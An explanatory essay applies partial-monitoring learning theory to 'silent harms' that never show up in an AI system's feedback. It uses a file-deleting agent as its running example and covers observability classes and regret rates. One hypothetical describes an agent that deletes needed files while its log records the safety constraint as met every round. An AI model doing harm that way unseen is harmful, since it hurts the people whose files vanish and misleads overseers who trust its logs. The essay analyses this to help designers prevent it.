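# Learning to avoid harms that never show up in the feedback

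## The problem, and how to write it down as two tables

Many AI systems learn from feedback. The system makes a choice, receives feedback such as a rating, a click, a test result or a numerical reward, and an algorithm shifts later choices towards those that brought good feedback. This works only to the extent that the feedback depends on what the choice did. A *silent harm* is one that leaves the feedback exactly as it would have been had no harm occurred. *Partial monitoring* is the branch of learning theory that studies repeated decisions in which the learner sees a signal that may not reveal its loss. We can use it to work out when a learner can still discover a silent harm and when no algorithm could.

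The standard example is called apple tasting. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes it. A fruit seller decides, one apple at a time, whether to taste each apple. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten, but nobody will buy it afterwards. An untasted apple sells for the same price whether or not it is rotten, and if customers who get rotten apples never complain, the seller can't tell which ones were bad. A seller who learns only from sales revenue will therefore keep selling untasted apples, even if half of them are rotten.

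*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of the same problem. A question-answering service has a weak, cheap language model and a strong, expensive one. For each question, it either serves the weak model's answer or pays for the strong model's. Serving the weak model's answer never reveals whether that answer was wrong.

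Noisy feedback is a different, milder problem. Suppose buyers complain about six in a hundred rotten apples and one in a hundred sound ones. A single complaint is weak evidence that an apple was rotten, but the complaint rate rises with the share of rotten apples, so a seller who knows those two figures can estimate that share from enough sales. If buyers complain equally often about both, the complaint rate doesn't depend on the share of rotten apples, and the seller can't estimate that share from any number of sales.

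Rare feedback is also different from missing feedback. In what reinforcement learning calls a sparse-reward task, the learner sees every reward, and nearly all of them really are zero. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) distinguishes these zeros from rewards the learner cannot observe, which it marks with a special blank symbol because they could have any value. Software that stores the blank as a zero treats missing information as evidence of safety. Hidden rewards are also different from hidden surroundings. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes "partially observable" problems, where the state of the world is hidden, from problems like this one, where the reward is hidden. A robot in fog, for example, cannot see its surroundings, but it can still learn from its collisions if it feels every one.

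### From full feedback to partial monitoring

Theorists sort repeated decision problems by what the learner sees after each round. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) defines *full feedback* as showing the learner the loss of every available action. Under *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, like a gambler who learns what one slot machine paid and nothing about the others. Under *partial monitoring*, the learner sees a signal that may equal its loss, be related to it, or have nothing to do with it. Full and bandit feedback are special cases of partial monitoring, and neither can express a silent harm.

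Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, describe the problem as a game over *n* rounds. In each round the world is in one of finitely many states, called the *outcome*, and the learner picks one of finitely many *actions* without seeing the outcome. The game uses two tables, each with a row per action and a column per outcome. The *loss table* L gives what the learner loses, and the *signal table* gives what it sees. The learner knows both tables before play begins, but not the sequence of outcomes, and it sees its loss only if the signal reveals it.

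An outcome describes the world and does not include the learner's action. In a table about harm, the "harmful" column therefore means that acting now would do harm, which can be true even in a round where the learner does nothing.

The usual yardstick is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If the learner plays action a_t in round *t* and the outcome is o_t, then

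$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} L(a_t, o_t) \;-\; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{n} L(a, o_t).$$

A learner succeeds in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than *n*, so that its average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. The two tables alone determine the slowest worst-case growth in regret that a learner can achieve.

### The running example

In each round, a system can act, refrain or check. For example, an AI agent that tidies a company's shared drive may find a file that looks unused. Deleting it causes a loss of 0 if nobody needs the file and 1 if somebody does. Leaving it causes a loss of 0.3 in either case. Asking around causes a loss of 0.5 in either case, but the agent learns whether anybody needs the file. People whose files vanish assume they mislaid them, so the agent gets no feedback after deleting a file. It also gets none after leaving a file alone.

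| Loss | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 1 |
| Refrain | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Check | 0.5 | 0.5 |

| Signal | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Act | blank | blank |
| Refrain | blank | blank |
| Check | "benign" | "harmful" |

Let *p* be the probability that a round is harmful. The expected loss is *p* for acting, 0.3 for refraining and 0.5 for checking. The system should act when *p* is below 0.3 and refrain when it is above 0.3. The loss from checking is always 0.2 higher than from refraining, so the only reason to check is the signal it provides.

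Suppose 20 of 100 rounds are harmful. Acting in every round loses 20, refraining in every round loses 30, and checking in every round loses 50, so the best single action is to act. A system that checks ten times, finds two harmful rounds, and acts in the other ninety loses 5 + 18 = 23, for a regret of 3. A system that acts in every round has zero regret, but it has deleted twenty files that people needed. Low regret means the system did about as well as the best single action, as measured by the loss table, and whether it also did little harm depends on the losses assigned in that table.

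### A price on harm or a budget for it

The running example treats harm as a *penalty* of one unit of loss, on the same scale as the 0.3 for refraining. The alternative is a *budget*. The designer removes harm from the loss table, so that acting has a loss of 0 in both columns, and counts harms in a separate table. The system must then minimise its loss while keeping the harm rate under a limit, say 5 rounds in 100.

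The two versions recommend different behaviour. If the system knows *p*, under the penalty it either always acts or never acts. Under the budget it acts as often as the limit allows, which, once *p* exceeds 0.05, means acting in a randomly chosen fraction 0.05/*p* of rounds. Such randomness is a general feature of budgets. Stradi and colleagues note that a constraint can rule out each action on its own and leave a random mixture as the best policy.

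| Probability of harm *p* | Penalty of 1: how often it acts | Resulting harm rate | Budget of 0.05: how often it acts | Resulting harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | always | 0.02 | always | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | always | 0.2 | 25% of rounds | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | never | 0 | 10% of rounds | 0.05 |

At *p* = 0.2, the budget prevents three quarters of the harm that the penalty allows. At *p* = 0.5, the budget allows more harm than the penalty, because the system isn't penalized for harm below the limit and causes as much as the limit permits. A designer can avoid both results by using the budget and the penalty together.

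Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that tuning a penalty, rather than setting a budget, is usually the wrong way to meet non-negotiable requirements. A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between harm and performance, but controls the level of harm only indirectly. Their small example asks for the lowest value of cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while sin *x* stays under some limit. For any fixed coefficient on sin *x*, the minimum of the weighted sum falls at an end of the interval, so the answer either breaks the limit or meets it with cos *x* at its highest. Something similar happens on the shared drive. At *p* = 0.2, the agent always deletes if the coefficient on harm is below 1.5 and never deletes if it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5 all mixtures tie, including the one the budget selects, so the penalised problem gives no reason to pick it. Ramirez and colleagues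 grant that for convex problems the right coefficient does make the constrained optimum a minimiser of the weighted sum. But the right coefficient here is 0.3/*p*, so finding it requires knowing *p*, which the feedback doesn't reveal.

Their other complaint is that coefficients weaken accountability, because lowering one can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is visible. That seems right, but nobody can check whether a stated limit on a silent harm is being met until somebody adds a signal for that harm.

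Budgets also require more informative feedback. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, points out that adding a constant to a loss leaves regret unchanged, whereas adding a constant to a constraint changes which actions are allowed. A harm meter that reads 0.1 too low on every action is therefore good enough for finding out which action is better, but not for keeping to a budget of 0.05. The shared drive avoids this problem because leaving a file alone certainly does no harm, which gives the meter a zero point. If every available action does some unknown amount of harm, the differences between actions don't determine how much harm any one of them does.

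How violations are added up also matters. Aggarwal compares a budget that later restraint can replenish with a "hard" count in which every violating round counts separately. When the learner sees noisy constraint values, it can keep regret to the order of √n and violation of the replenishable budget to the order of √(n log n). If the learner does not know the distribution of the noise, no algorithm can keep both the regret and the hard count growing more slowly than *n*. The proof compares two worlds. In one, the limit is fixed and the readings vary randomly; in the other, the readings are exact and the limit varies. The learner observes the same thing in both, but behaviour that is safe in the first world repeatedly breaks the limit in the second. So even when a harm does reach the feedback, the feedback may not show whether a particular round broke the limit.

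Seeing the constraints in full is not always enough either. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and co-authors that if the constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round, no learner can guarantee that both its regret and its violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds. *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring* (2011) develops the general theory for budgets under partial monitoring, which treats losses as vectors with harm as one component. The running example keeps harm inside the loss, which leaves the simpler question of which action is better.

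### What safe reinforcement learning takes for granted

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to earn reward within safety limits, and it mostly sets those limits as budgets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent receives two numbers after every step, a reward and a cost, and must maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost below a threshold. The cost is typically a collision indicator, according to *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026).

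Even in work about missing information, the agent receives the cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) hides the state of the world from the agent but still gives it the cost of each step. Most papers leave this premise implicit. *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra, 2025) states it as its first assumption, called "Harm Observability": a harm signal exists, can be computed from each transition between states, and is defined by the designers. The agents learn to predict and avoid harm that the designers have already made measurable.

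A common method, which Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration, shows what happens when the premise fails. The method attaches an adjustable weight to the constraint. After each step, the weight rises if the measured cost was over the limit and falls, though never below zero, if it was under. If this method runs on the shared drive with a limit of 0.05 and the software records blanks as zero cost, every measurement is under the limit, so the weight starts at zero and stays there. Every step of the algorithm works as designed, but the agent deletes everything, and the log records the constraint as satisfied in every round while the true harm rate is *p*.

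Li and colleagues relax the premise slightly by assuming that nobody can write the cost down. They infer it from people who compare recorded behaviour and label it safe or unsafe. This helps with harms that people can recognise but not define, provided they can see the harm in the recording.

### Three ways to get the tables wrong

The tables are a model of the problem, so any later test of whether the system can learn applies only to that model. Three errors are easy to make when writing the tables, and two of them make the test result reassuring when it should be worrying.

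**An outcome that nobody listed.** Suppose some files matter to a contractor whom the agent never thinks to ask. The true loss table has a third column:

| | Benign | Harmful | Harmful to someone nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from acting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal from checking | "benign" | "harmful" | "benign" |

The first and third columns now have the same signal under every action but different losses, so no number of checks can tell them apart. The two-column table did not show this problem. The language-model service has a similar gap. Balagopalan and colleagues list two outcomes, the weak model agreeing or disagreeing with the strong one, and assume the strong model is correct. They therefore count a round as a success when both models make the same mistake.

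Allowing for too many possibilities can also mislead. Kirschner and colleagues describe a game with a single signal in which the first action is best under every listed outcome, so the learner needs no feedback. They then keep the same tables but widen the set of worlds the learner must allow for, and every learner does badly in some of them. Similarly, a designer of the file-tidying agent who has independent grounds to believe that *p* is under 0.3 can let it act without any signal. Assumptions about which worlds are possible can determine whether a learner does well, so they deserve as much scrutiny as the tables.

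**An informative action left out.** Checking is never the best action in the running example, so a designer might delete its row. Every remaining signal would then be blank, and the system could no longer learn anything. Lattimore and Szepesvári stress that actions which are never the best choice can decide whether a task is learnable. In their example, a spam filter may answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". Only "don't know" reveals what the message was, and it incurs a fixed loss. Without it, the learner gets the same signal whichever action it takes, so it cannot learn. The loss from an informative action is often small compared with the loss from not knowing which action is best. If *p* might be 0.1 or 0.5, thirty checks add at most 12 to the loss compared with the best action, and they almost always settle which value is correct. Settling on the wrong action adds 200 over a thousand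 rounds.

Algorithms can make this error even when the designer has kept the row. Many explore by *optimism*: they assume that an untried option is good until experience corrects them. Parisi and colleagues show how this fails in a small corridor world with a low-value coin near the agent and a high-value coin far away. The agent can see what a coin was worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. The optimistic agent never presses it, because pressing carries a known penalty and the agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, so it always takes the nearer coin. Adding informative rewards at every other step does not fix this. An optimistic agent on the shared drive would start by assuming that deletion is harmless, and blanks in the feedback would never correct that assumption.

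**A signal taken to be truthful.** The signal table in the running example assumes that checks never err. Early convergence results for reinforcement learning with hidden rewards relied on a similar condition, which Parisi et al. call a "truthful monitor", where the learner sees either the true reward or a blank. If colleagues instead miss four in ten of the needed files when asked, and the true *p* is 0.4, the checks come back "harmful" 24% of the time. Because 0.24 is below 0.3, the agent deletes the files and loses 0.4 a round on average, when it would have lost 0.3 by leaving them alone. More checks only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure. The remedy is to split each column by whether the check is right, although the agent can then distinguish less. If the designer knows the error rate, dividing 0.24 by 0.6 recovers the true 0.4, but the error rate has to come from a source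 other than the checks.

### Can anyone list the harms?

All of this starts from a list of outcomes, and Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no such list can be complete for any system where harm is "defined external to its specifications". The argument compares two quantities from information theory. The entropy of harm measures the uncertainty about what counts as harmful before consulting any specification. The mutual information between harm and the specification measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that the entropy always exceeds the mutual information, so every specification misses some harm.

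The difference between those two quantities is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about harm that remains once one knows the specification. It is above zero exactly when the specification leaves some cases unsettled. If "external" means that facts outside the specification help determine what is harmful, the conclusion follows at once because it nearly restates the premise. The gap is zero when written rules define all of a system's harms, as with illegal moves in chess. For systems that deal with people, the premise is believable, and Young is right that more data on past harms would not remove the gap. But the inequality doesn't show how large the gap is, since it holds whether a specification misjudges one case in a billion or half of all cases.

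*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how many bits of information about the designer's true preferences an objective must carry to be safe. It shows that, under certain conditions, this number is impractically large for a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The result depends heavily on those conditions, and the central one is that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal ends far worse than behaving randomly. Under those conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and so is an agent whose capability is suitably limited. In the tables, a weak system mostly stays within the columns its designers thought of, while a strong one is more likely to reach the others. A missing column is therefore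 a more serious error for a system that will grow more capable.

Neither argument bears on learning once the list is fixed, and being able to specify a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning about it. Without the checking row, the running example still defines the harm completely, as a 1 in a known cell, but the system can't learn how often the harm occurs. Nobody can write down what makes a file matter to a colleague, but an agent that asks the colleague doesn't need a definition as long as it can rely on the answer.

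Young's argument does call for an allowance for unlisted harms. Suppose harms of kinds nobody listed, which checks report as "benign", occur in at most a share *u* of rounds. The expected loss from acting is then between *p* and *p* + *u*, where *p* is the share of harmful rounds that checks can find. The agent should still refrain when *p* is above 0.3 and can still safely act when *p* is below 0.3 − *u*. If *u* is 0.02, only values of *p* between 0.28 and 0.3 are uncertain. The agent cannot get *u* from its own signals, because by construction they are the same whether or not unlisted harms occur.

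## Testing whether a harm can be learned about, and how fast

A designer can use the loss table and the signal table to calculate whether any algorithm could learn to avoid the harm, and how fast the best algorithm could learn. The calculation needs no data, so the designer can do it before the system takes its first action. It takes a few lines of arithmetic for the shared drive and routine linear algebra for larger tables.

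### The test, step by step

The first step is to find where each action is best. On the shared drive, deleting is best when *p* is between 0 and 0.3, and leaving is best between 0.3 and 1. Theorists call each range the action's *cell*. Checking is never best, so it has no cell. With three outcomes, the possible distributions fill a triangle instead of a line, and the cells divide the triangle into polygons.

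The next step is to list the *neighbouring actions*, the pairs whose cells share a full boundary. On a line the boundary is a point, and in a triangle it is a line segment, so two polygons that meet only at a corner are not neighbours. The learner only has to compare neighbours because, as Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) explain in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, an action that has a cell but is not currently the best always has a neighbour with a lower expected loss. The shared drive has one pair of neighbours, deleting and leaving.

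The next step is to write the difference in loss between the two neighbours as a row of numbers, one per outcome. Deleting a benign file gives a loss 0.3 lower than leaving it, and deleting a needed file gives a loss 0.7 higher, so the row is (−0.3, 0.7).

The signals can be written as rows too. Each signal that an action can produce gets a row with a 1 under every outcome that produces it and a 0 under the others. Deleting and leaving both give a blank whatever the outcome, so each has the single row (1, 1). Checking has two rows, (1, 0) for "benign" and (0, 1) for "harmful". Only which outcomes share a signal matters, not what the signals are called, so a colleague who always answered "harmful" for benign files and "benign" for needed ones would be just as informative.

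Finally, ask whether some weighted sum of the signal rows equals the loss difference.

| Actions available | Signal rows | Do they produce (−0.3, 0.7)? |
|---|---|---|
| Act, refrain | (1, 1) | No, every multiple of (1, 1) has two equal entries |
| Act, refrain, check | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Yes, −0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) |

Averaging a signal row over the outcomes gives the frequency of that signal. The learner can estimate these frequencies by playing the action and counting the signals, so it can also estimate any weighted sum of them. This is why the question is about weighted sums. If no weighted sum of the frequencies gives a quantity, the learner cannot estimate that quantity, however long it counts.

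The test also detects the problem with the contractor's files. Their extra column makes the loss difference (−0.3, 0.7, 0.7). Every signal row now has equal first and third entries, so every weighted sum of those rows does too, and none can equal the loss difference.

### Global and local observability

The same test can be written as a formula, which also tells the learner how to do the estimating. Let *L*(*a*, *o*) be the loss and *S*(*a*, *o*) the signal when the learner plays action *a* and the outcome is *o*. Two actions *a* and *b* are globally observable if there is a function *v*, giving a number to each combination of action and signal, such that

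$$\sum_{c} v\big(c, S(c,o)\big) = L(a,o) - L(b,o) \quad \text{for every outcome } o,$$

where the sum runs over all actions *c*. A game is *globally observable* if this holds for every pair of neighbours. It is *locally observable* if, in addition, *v* can be zero for every action that is not itself optimal wherever *a* and *b* tie. Zhang and Tewari (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, prove that the formula and the weighted sums of rows give the same answer.

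On the shared drive, *v* is 0.7 for a check that comes back "harmful", −0.3 for one that comes back "benign", and 0 for every blank. The agent doesn't check in every round, so it corrects for the rounds it skips by dividing *v* by the probability of the action it took. If it checks with probability 0.1, it records 7 for a harmful result, −3 for a benign one and 0 when it doesn't check. Over many rounds these records average *p* − 0.3, which is the expected loss of deleting minus that of leaving. The less often the agent checks, the more extreme its nonzero records are and the more its estimate varies.

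To satisfy the formula, the learner only needs to be able to estimate the differences between the actions' losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári note in their 2018 paper that even in some easy games the learner cannot estimate the loss of each action. Kirschner and colleagues give an example in which the learner picks two options at a time, incurs the loss of both, and sees only how much better one was than the other. The learner can quickly find the least harmful option without ever finding out how harmful it is. So even in a game that passes this test, the learner can have no way to keep to a harm budget.

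The shared drive with checking is globally observable but not locally observable. Deleting and leaving produce only blanks, and both lose 0.3 at *p* = 0.3. Checking loses 0.5 there, so it isn't optimal.

### Four classes

The *classification theorem* sorts every game with finitely many actions and outcomes into one of four classes, according to the lowest worst-case regret a learner can achieve over *n* rounds. The shared drive example can fall into any of the four, depending on how much loss a check adds.

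| Class | Condition | Best worst-case regret grows as | Shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcomes | 0 | Checking is free |
| Easy | Locally observable | √*n*, up to logarithmic factors | Checking costs at most 0.3 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | *n* to the power 2/3 | Checking costs more than 0.3 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | *n* | No checking |

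If checking has a loss of exactly 0.3, the same as leaving the file, it is optimal at the tie and the agent can use it. If checking has a smaller loss, leaving a file is never the best choice. Deleting and checking are then the neighbours, and a check shows the difference between them.

No finite game falls between the classes. For example, none has a best worst-case regret that grows as *n* to the power 0.6. The differences between the classes widen with time. The table leaves out constants except in the last column, which uses the 0.1 per round derived below for the shared drive without checks.

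| Rounds | Easy | Hard | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | at least 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | at least 100,000 |

### Why a hopeless game is hopeless

Without the checks, the agent sees only blanks, so it behaves the same way in a world where *p* is 0.1 as in one where *p* is 0.5. It should delete files in the first world and leave them alone in the second. In either world, each wrong choice adds 0.2 of avoidable loss.

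Suppose the agent deletes a share *f* of the files. Its average regret per round is 0.2 × (1 − *f*) when *p* is 0.1 and 0.2 × *f* when *p* is 0.5. These add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent therefore has an expected regret of at least 1,000 in one of the worlds. This holds for every rule for turning signals into actions, including random ones, so a better algorithm or a larger model would not help. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, the same reasoning gives a worst-case average regret of at least 0.21 per round instead of 0.1.

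Every hopeless game contains a pair of worlds like this. When the signal rows cannot produce a loss difference, it follows from linear algebra that some shift in the distribution of outcomes changes the loss difference but leaves the frequency of every signal unchanged. If the shift starts from a distribution where the two neighbours tie, small moves in opposite directions make different neighbours better, while the signal frequencies stay the same.

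### Where the two-thirds comes from

With checks at 0.5 each, the agent has to pay for what it learns. Suppose it checks *m* times and then settles on whichever action looks better. Each check costs at most a fixed amount more than the best action, so the checks add regret of order *m*. After *m* checks, the agent's estimate of *p* is typically off by something like 1/√*m*. If the true *p* is within that distance of 0.3, the agent may settle on the wrong action and lose about 1/√*m* in each remaining round. The total is of order

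$$m + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Increasing the number of checks, *m*, raises the first term and lowers the second. Over *n* rounds, the two terms are equal when *m* is *n* to the power 2/3, and each term then also equals *n* to the power 2/3. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 464 checks.

The constants can matter as much as the exponent. Suppose each round on the shared drive has the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the other rounds. With the actual losses in the table, an agent that makes about 150 checks and then commits has an expected regret of at most about 100 over 10,000 rounds, whatever *p* is.

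No schedule of checks can improve on the exponent of 2/3. Suppose *p* is either 0.3 − ε or 0.3 + ε, for some small ε. The agent needs about 1/ε² checks to find out which, and each check adds about 0.2 of avoidable loss. If the agent makes far fewer checks, it will often choose wrongly in at least one of the two cases and lose around ε*n*. When ε is *n* to the power −1/3, both losses are of order *n* to the power 2/3.

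In an easy game, each check adds less regret when learning is harder. Suppose a check has a loss of 0.3, the same as leaving the file. When *p* is 0.3 − ε, the expected loss from a check is only ε more than from deleting, so 1/ε² checks add about 1/ε in total. The agent's regret is roughly the smaller of 1/ε and ε*n*, which is never more than √*n*. Bartók and colleagues use this argument to explain why their earlier algorithm for easy games works.

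### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Worst-case results for hard games can be too pessimistic in practice, since nobody arranges the files on a shared drive to mislead the agent. The two-thirds rate comes from values of *p* so close to 0.3 that the choice of action hardly matters. If *p* is 0.1, a few dozen checks are almost always enough to show which action is better. Bartók and colleagues built an algorithm whose regret grows as if a hard game were easy when the outcome distribution lies in an "easy region", and it does not need to know this in advance. They apply it to a seller who has to set prices without seeing what customers would have been willing to pay. That game is hard in general, but under some additional assumptions about the customers the algorithm's regret grows as √*n*, up to logarithmic factors.

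The objection fails for hopeless games because the two-world argument has no adversary. In each world, every round is harmful with a fixed probability, independently of the other rounds. The argument requires only that both worlds are possible and that the agent cannot tell them apart from anything it observes. Researchers have also proved the classification for games with independent random outcomes, with the same four classes.

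Putting probabilities on the two worlds doesn't help the agent learn either. Suppose the designer assigns a 90% probability to *p* being 0.1 and 10% to it being 0.5. Deleting everything then has an expected regret of only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per round. After a million deletions, the designer should still assign the same probabilities, because a blank is equally likely in both worlds. The 0.02 figure therefore depends on the original guess, which the feedback can't correct if it was wrong.

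Outside knowledge helps when it rules out one of the worlds, so that the agent can use its signals to tell apart the remaining worlds that matter. In the earlier case of colleagues who fail to recognise some of the needed files, the game is hopeless if their miss rate could be anything, for the same reason as with the contractor's files. If the designer knows that the miss rate is 40%, the agent can estimate the loss difference by scoring each "harmful" result as about 1.37 instead of 0.7.

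### How an action that is never best can decide the class

When there are only two outcomes, an action either reveals the outcome completely or reveals nothing. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, use this to give a test that needs no algebra. List the actions that are best for some value of *p*, in order from the lowest *p* to the highest. If the list has at least two actions and no two silent actions stand next to each other, the game is easy. If two silent actions are adjacent but some other action reveals the outcome, the game is hard, even if that other action is never the best choice. If no action reveals anything, the game is hopeless. (Their proof leaves out a few borderline games in which a revealing action ties for best at a single point.)

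Apple tasting is easy by this rule. Tasting is the best action when most apples are rotten, so the list is "sell, taste", and tasting reveals the outcome. The choice between a weak and a strong language model has the same structure, since calling the strong model is best on questions that the weak one usually gets wrong. On the shared drive, the list is "delete, leave", and neither action reveals the outcome. Checking can't make the game easy because it is not on the list, but the game would be hopeless without it.

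The rule also suggests how to improve a design. Suppose the agent gets a fourth option, moving the file to an archive and leaving a link in its place. Archiving carries a loss of 0.1 for storage, plus 0.3 for the inconvenience if somebody needs the file, and the agent can see whether anybody uses the link. It is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.67. The list is now "delete, archive, leave", with the revealing action in the middle, and the game is easy. If the agent couldn't see the link being used, archiving would reduce the damage just as much, but the game would stay hard. A designer choosing between safeguards of similar cost should therefore prefer an informative one that the system would sometimes choose even without the information it provides.

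Intuition about how much feedback is enough becomes less reliable with more outcomes. Zhang and Tewari study systems that rank a fixed set of items and then learn how relevant the top few were. With ten items and a loss that depends on the whole order, such as the number of pairs ranked the wrong way round, the game is hard when the system learns the relevance of anywhere from one to eight items, and becomes easy only at nine. This is because two neighbouring rankings can differ only in the order of the last two items, and with eight visible, neither ranking reveals the relevance of either. If the loss depends only on how many relevant items are among the top few, the game is easy even when the system learns the relevance of a single item. The order within the top few doesn't affect that loss, so the system can put any of those items in the visible position without increasing it.

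The two ranking tasks can have identical feedback but different speeds of learning. So whether feedback is good enough depends on which loss the system is trying to reduce.

### Who proved it

Establishing the four classes took about twenty years. Aldo Rustichini began the study of partial monitoring in 1999, using a different definition of regret that still allows meaningful guarantees in hopeless games. In 2001 Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer introduced the finite games described here. They found the condition now called global observability, proved that regret must grow in proportion to *n* without it, and showed how to keep regret to about *n* to the power 3/4 when it holds.

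In 2006 Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz lowered the exponent to 2/3 and showed that this is the lowest possible exponent for one game, in which a spam filter incurs a loss whenever it asks for the correct label. They also knew of many games in which regret grows only as √*n*, and asked what distinguishes them. Antos and colleagues answered this for games with two outcomes. In 2011 Bartók and co-authors found the general condition, local observability, for games with random outcomes, and Dean Foster and Alexander Rakhlin then extended the result to games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes.

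Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, brought these results together but left one type of game open. An example is the spam filter when "don't know" has a loss of exactly 0.5, against 1 for a wrong guess. "Don't know" is then optimal only when spam and genuine mail are equally common, where it ties with both guesses. It is still informative, but the existing algorithms could not determine how often to use it. In 2018 Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification by proving that such games are easy if they are locally observable. They also corrected errors in the earlier proofs.

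### How algorithms use the estimates

In a hard game, an agent can achieve the right rate by checking in a small random fraction of rounds and otherwise taking the action that currently looks best. Spreading the checks over the whole period, instead of making them all at the start, protects the agent if the share of harmful files changes later.

Easy games require more careful algorithms, because checking at a fixed rate adds too much loss to achieve √*n* regret. *NeighborhoodWatch2*, the algorithm in Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper, keeps a separate set of estimates for each action, comparing its loss with those of its neighbours. It turns each set into probabilities, and a neighbour's probability shrinks exponentially as its estimated total loss grows. The algorithm then computes how often a random walk that follows these probabilities from action to action would visit each action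 in the long run. It uses those frequencies as its probabilities for choosing actions.

Next it moves a little probability from pairs of neighbouring actions to any informative action that is optimal where the two tie. This doesn't change the expected loss, because the loss row of such an action is a weighted average of its two neighbours' rows. Finally, it gives every action a small extra chance of being played, draws an action, observes the signal and updates the scoreboards with the estimator described above.

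Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) replaced much of this machinery in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*. Their algorithm first computes provisional probabilities from the estimated losses. It then solves an optimisation problem to find better probabilities and an estimator, trading off extra expected loss against how erratic the estimates will be.

Suppose "don't know" carries a loss of 0.25, and the spam filter provisionally plans to answer "spam" with probability 0.5, "not spam" with 0.3 and "don't know" with 0.2. It can move 0.3 from each guess to "don't know", which leaves 0.2, 0 and 0.8. An even split between the two guesses has an expected loss of 0.5 and reveals nothing, whereas "don't know" has a loss of 0.25 and reveals the answer. The change therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.15 whether or not the message is spam, and makes the filter four times as likely to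 learn the answer.

The guarantee for this algorithm shows how much a rate can hide. In an easy game without borderline actions, its expected regret is at most

$$2\,m\,k^{3/2}\sqrt{3\,n\log k},$$

where *k* is the number of actions and *m* is now the largest number of different signals that any one action can give. For the spam filter, *k* is 3 and *m* is 2, so over 10,000 messages the bound is about 3,770. But a filter that answered "don't know" every time would have a regret of at most 2,500. The guarantee says nothing useful until the number of messages is more than twice as large. The algorithm may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but a designer with only a few thousand rounds should simulate the system instead of relying on its class.

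### Larger tasks

A table with one column per outcome soon becomes unmanageable. If each of twenty actions may or may not be harmful in a given round, the table needs about a million columns. *Linear* partial monitoring replaces the columns with a list of unknown numbers, here one for each action. Every loss and every signal is a known weighted sum of those numbers, possibly with noise. Kirschner and colleagues proved that the same four classes apply when there are finitely many actions and the unknown numbers stay fixed. The test is also much the same, and checks whether the difference between two actions' loss weights is a weighted sum of the signals' weights.

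In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) let an adversary change the unknown numbers every round, provided it fixes the whole sequence in advance. They adapt exploration by optimisation to this case and achieve the usual rates for easy and hard games, with constants that reflect how well the signals align with the losses.

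In one of their examples, each action's signal is mostly the average loss of all the actions, plus a small fraction ε of that action's own loss. The game is easy for every ε above zero, because subtracting two actions' signals and dividing by ε gives the difference between their losses. But if ε is 0.01, the learner has to multiply every difference by 100, which also multiplies any fluctuations in the signals. A harm that affects the feedback only very slightly can therefore take too long to learn about, even when the game belongs to the easy class.

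Their results assume that the unknown numbers can vary in every direction around zero. If they were all zero, every action would have the same loss. The shared drive as written breaks this assumption, because checking a file always adds 0.2 more loss than leaving it. The version by Kirschner and colleagues lets the designer restrict the unknown numbers, so it covers fixed losses like this one and ordinary tables, but only when outcomes are random. Neither result extends to every large problem. With infinitely many outcomes, the best regret can grow at rates anywhere between √*n* and *n*. With a continuous range of actions, the rate also depends on the shape of that range, and a full classification is still an open problem.

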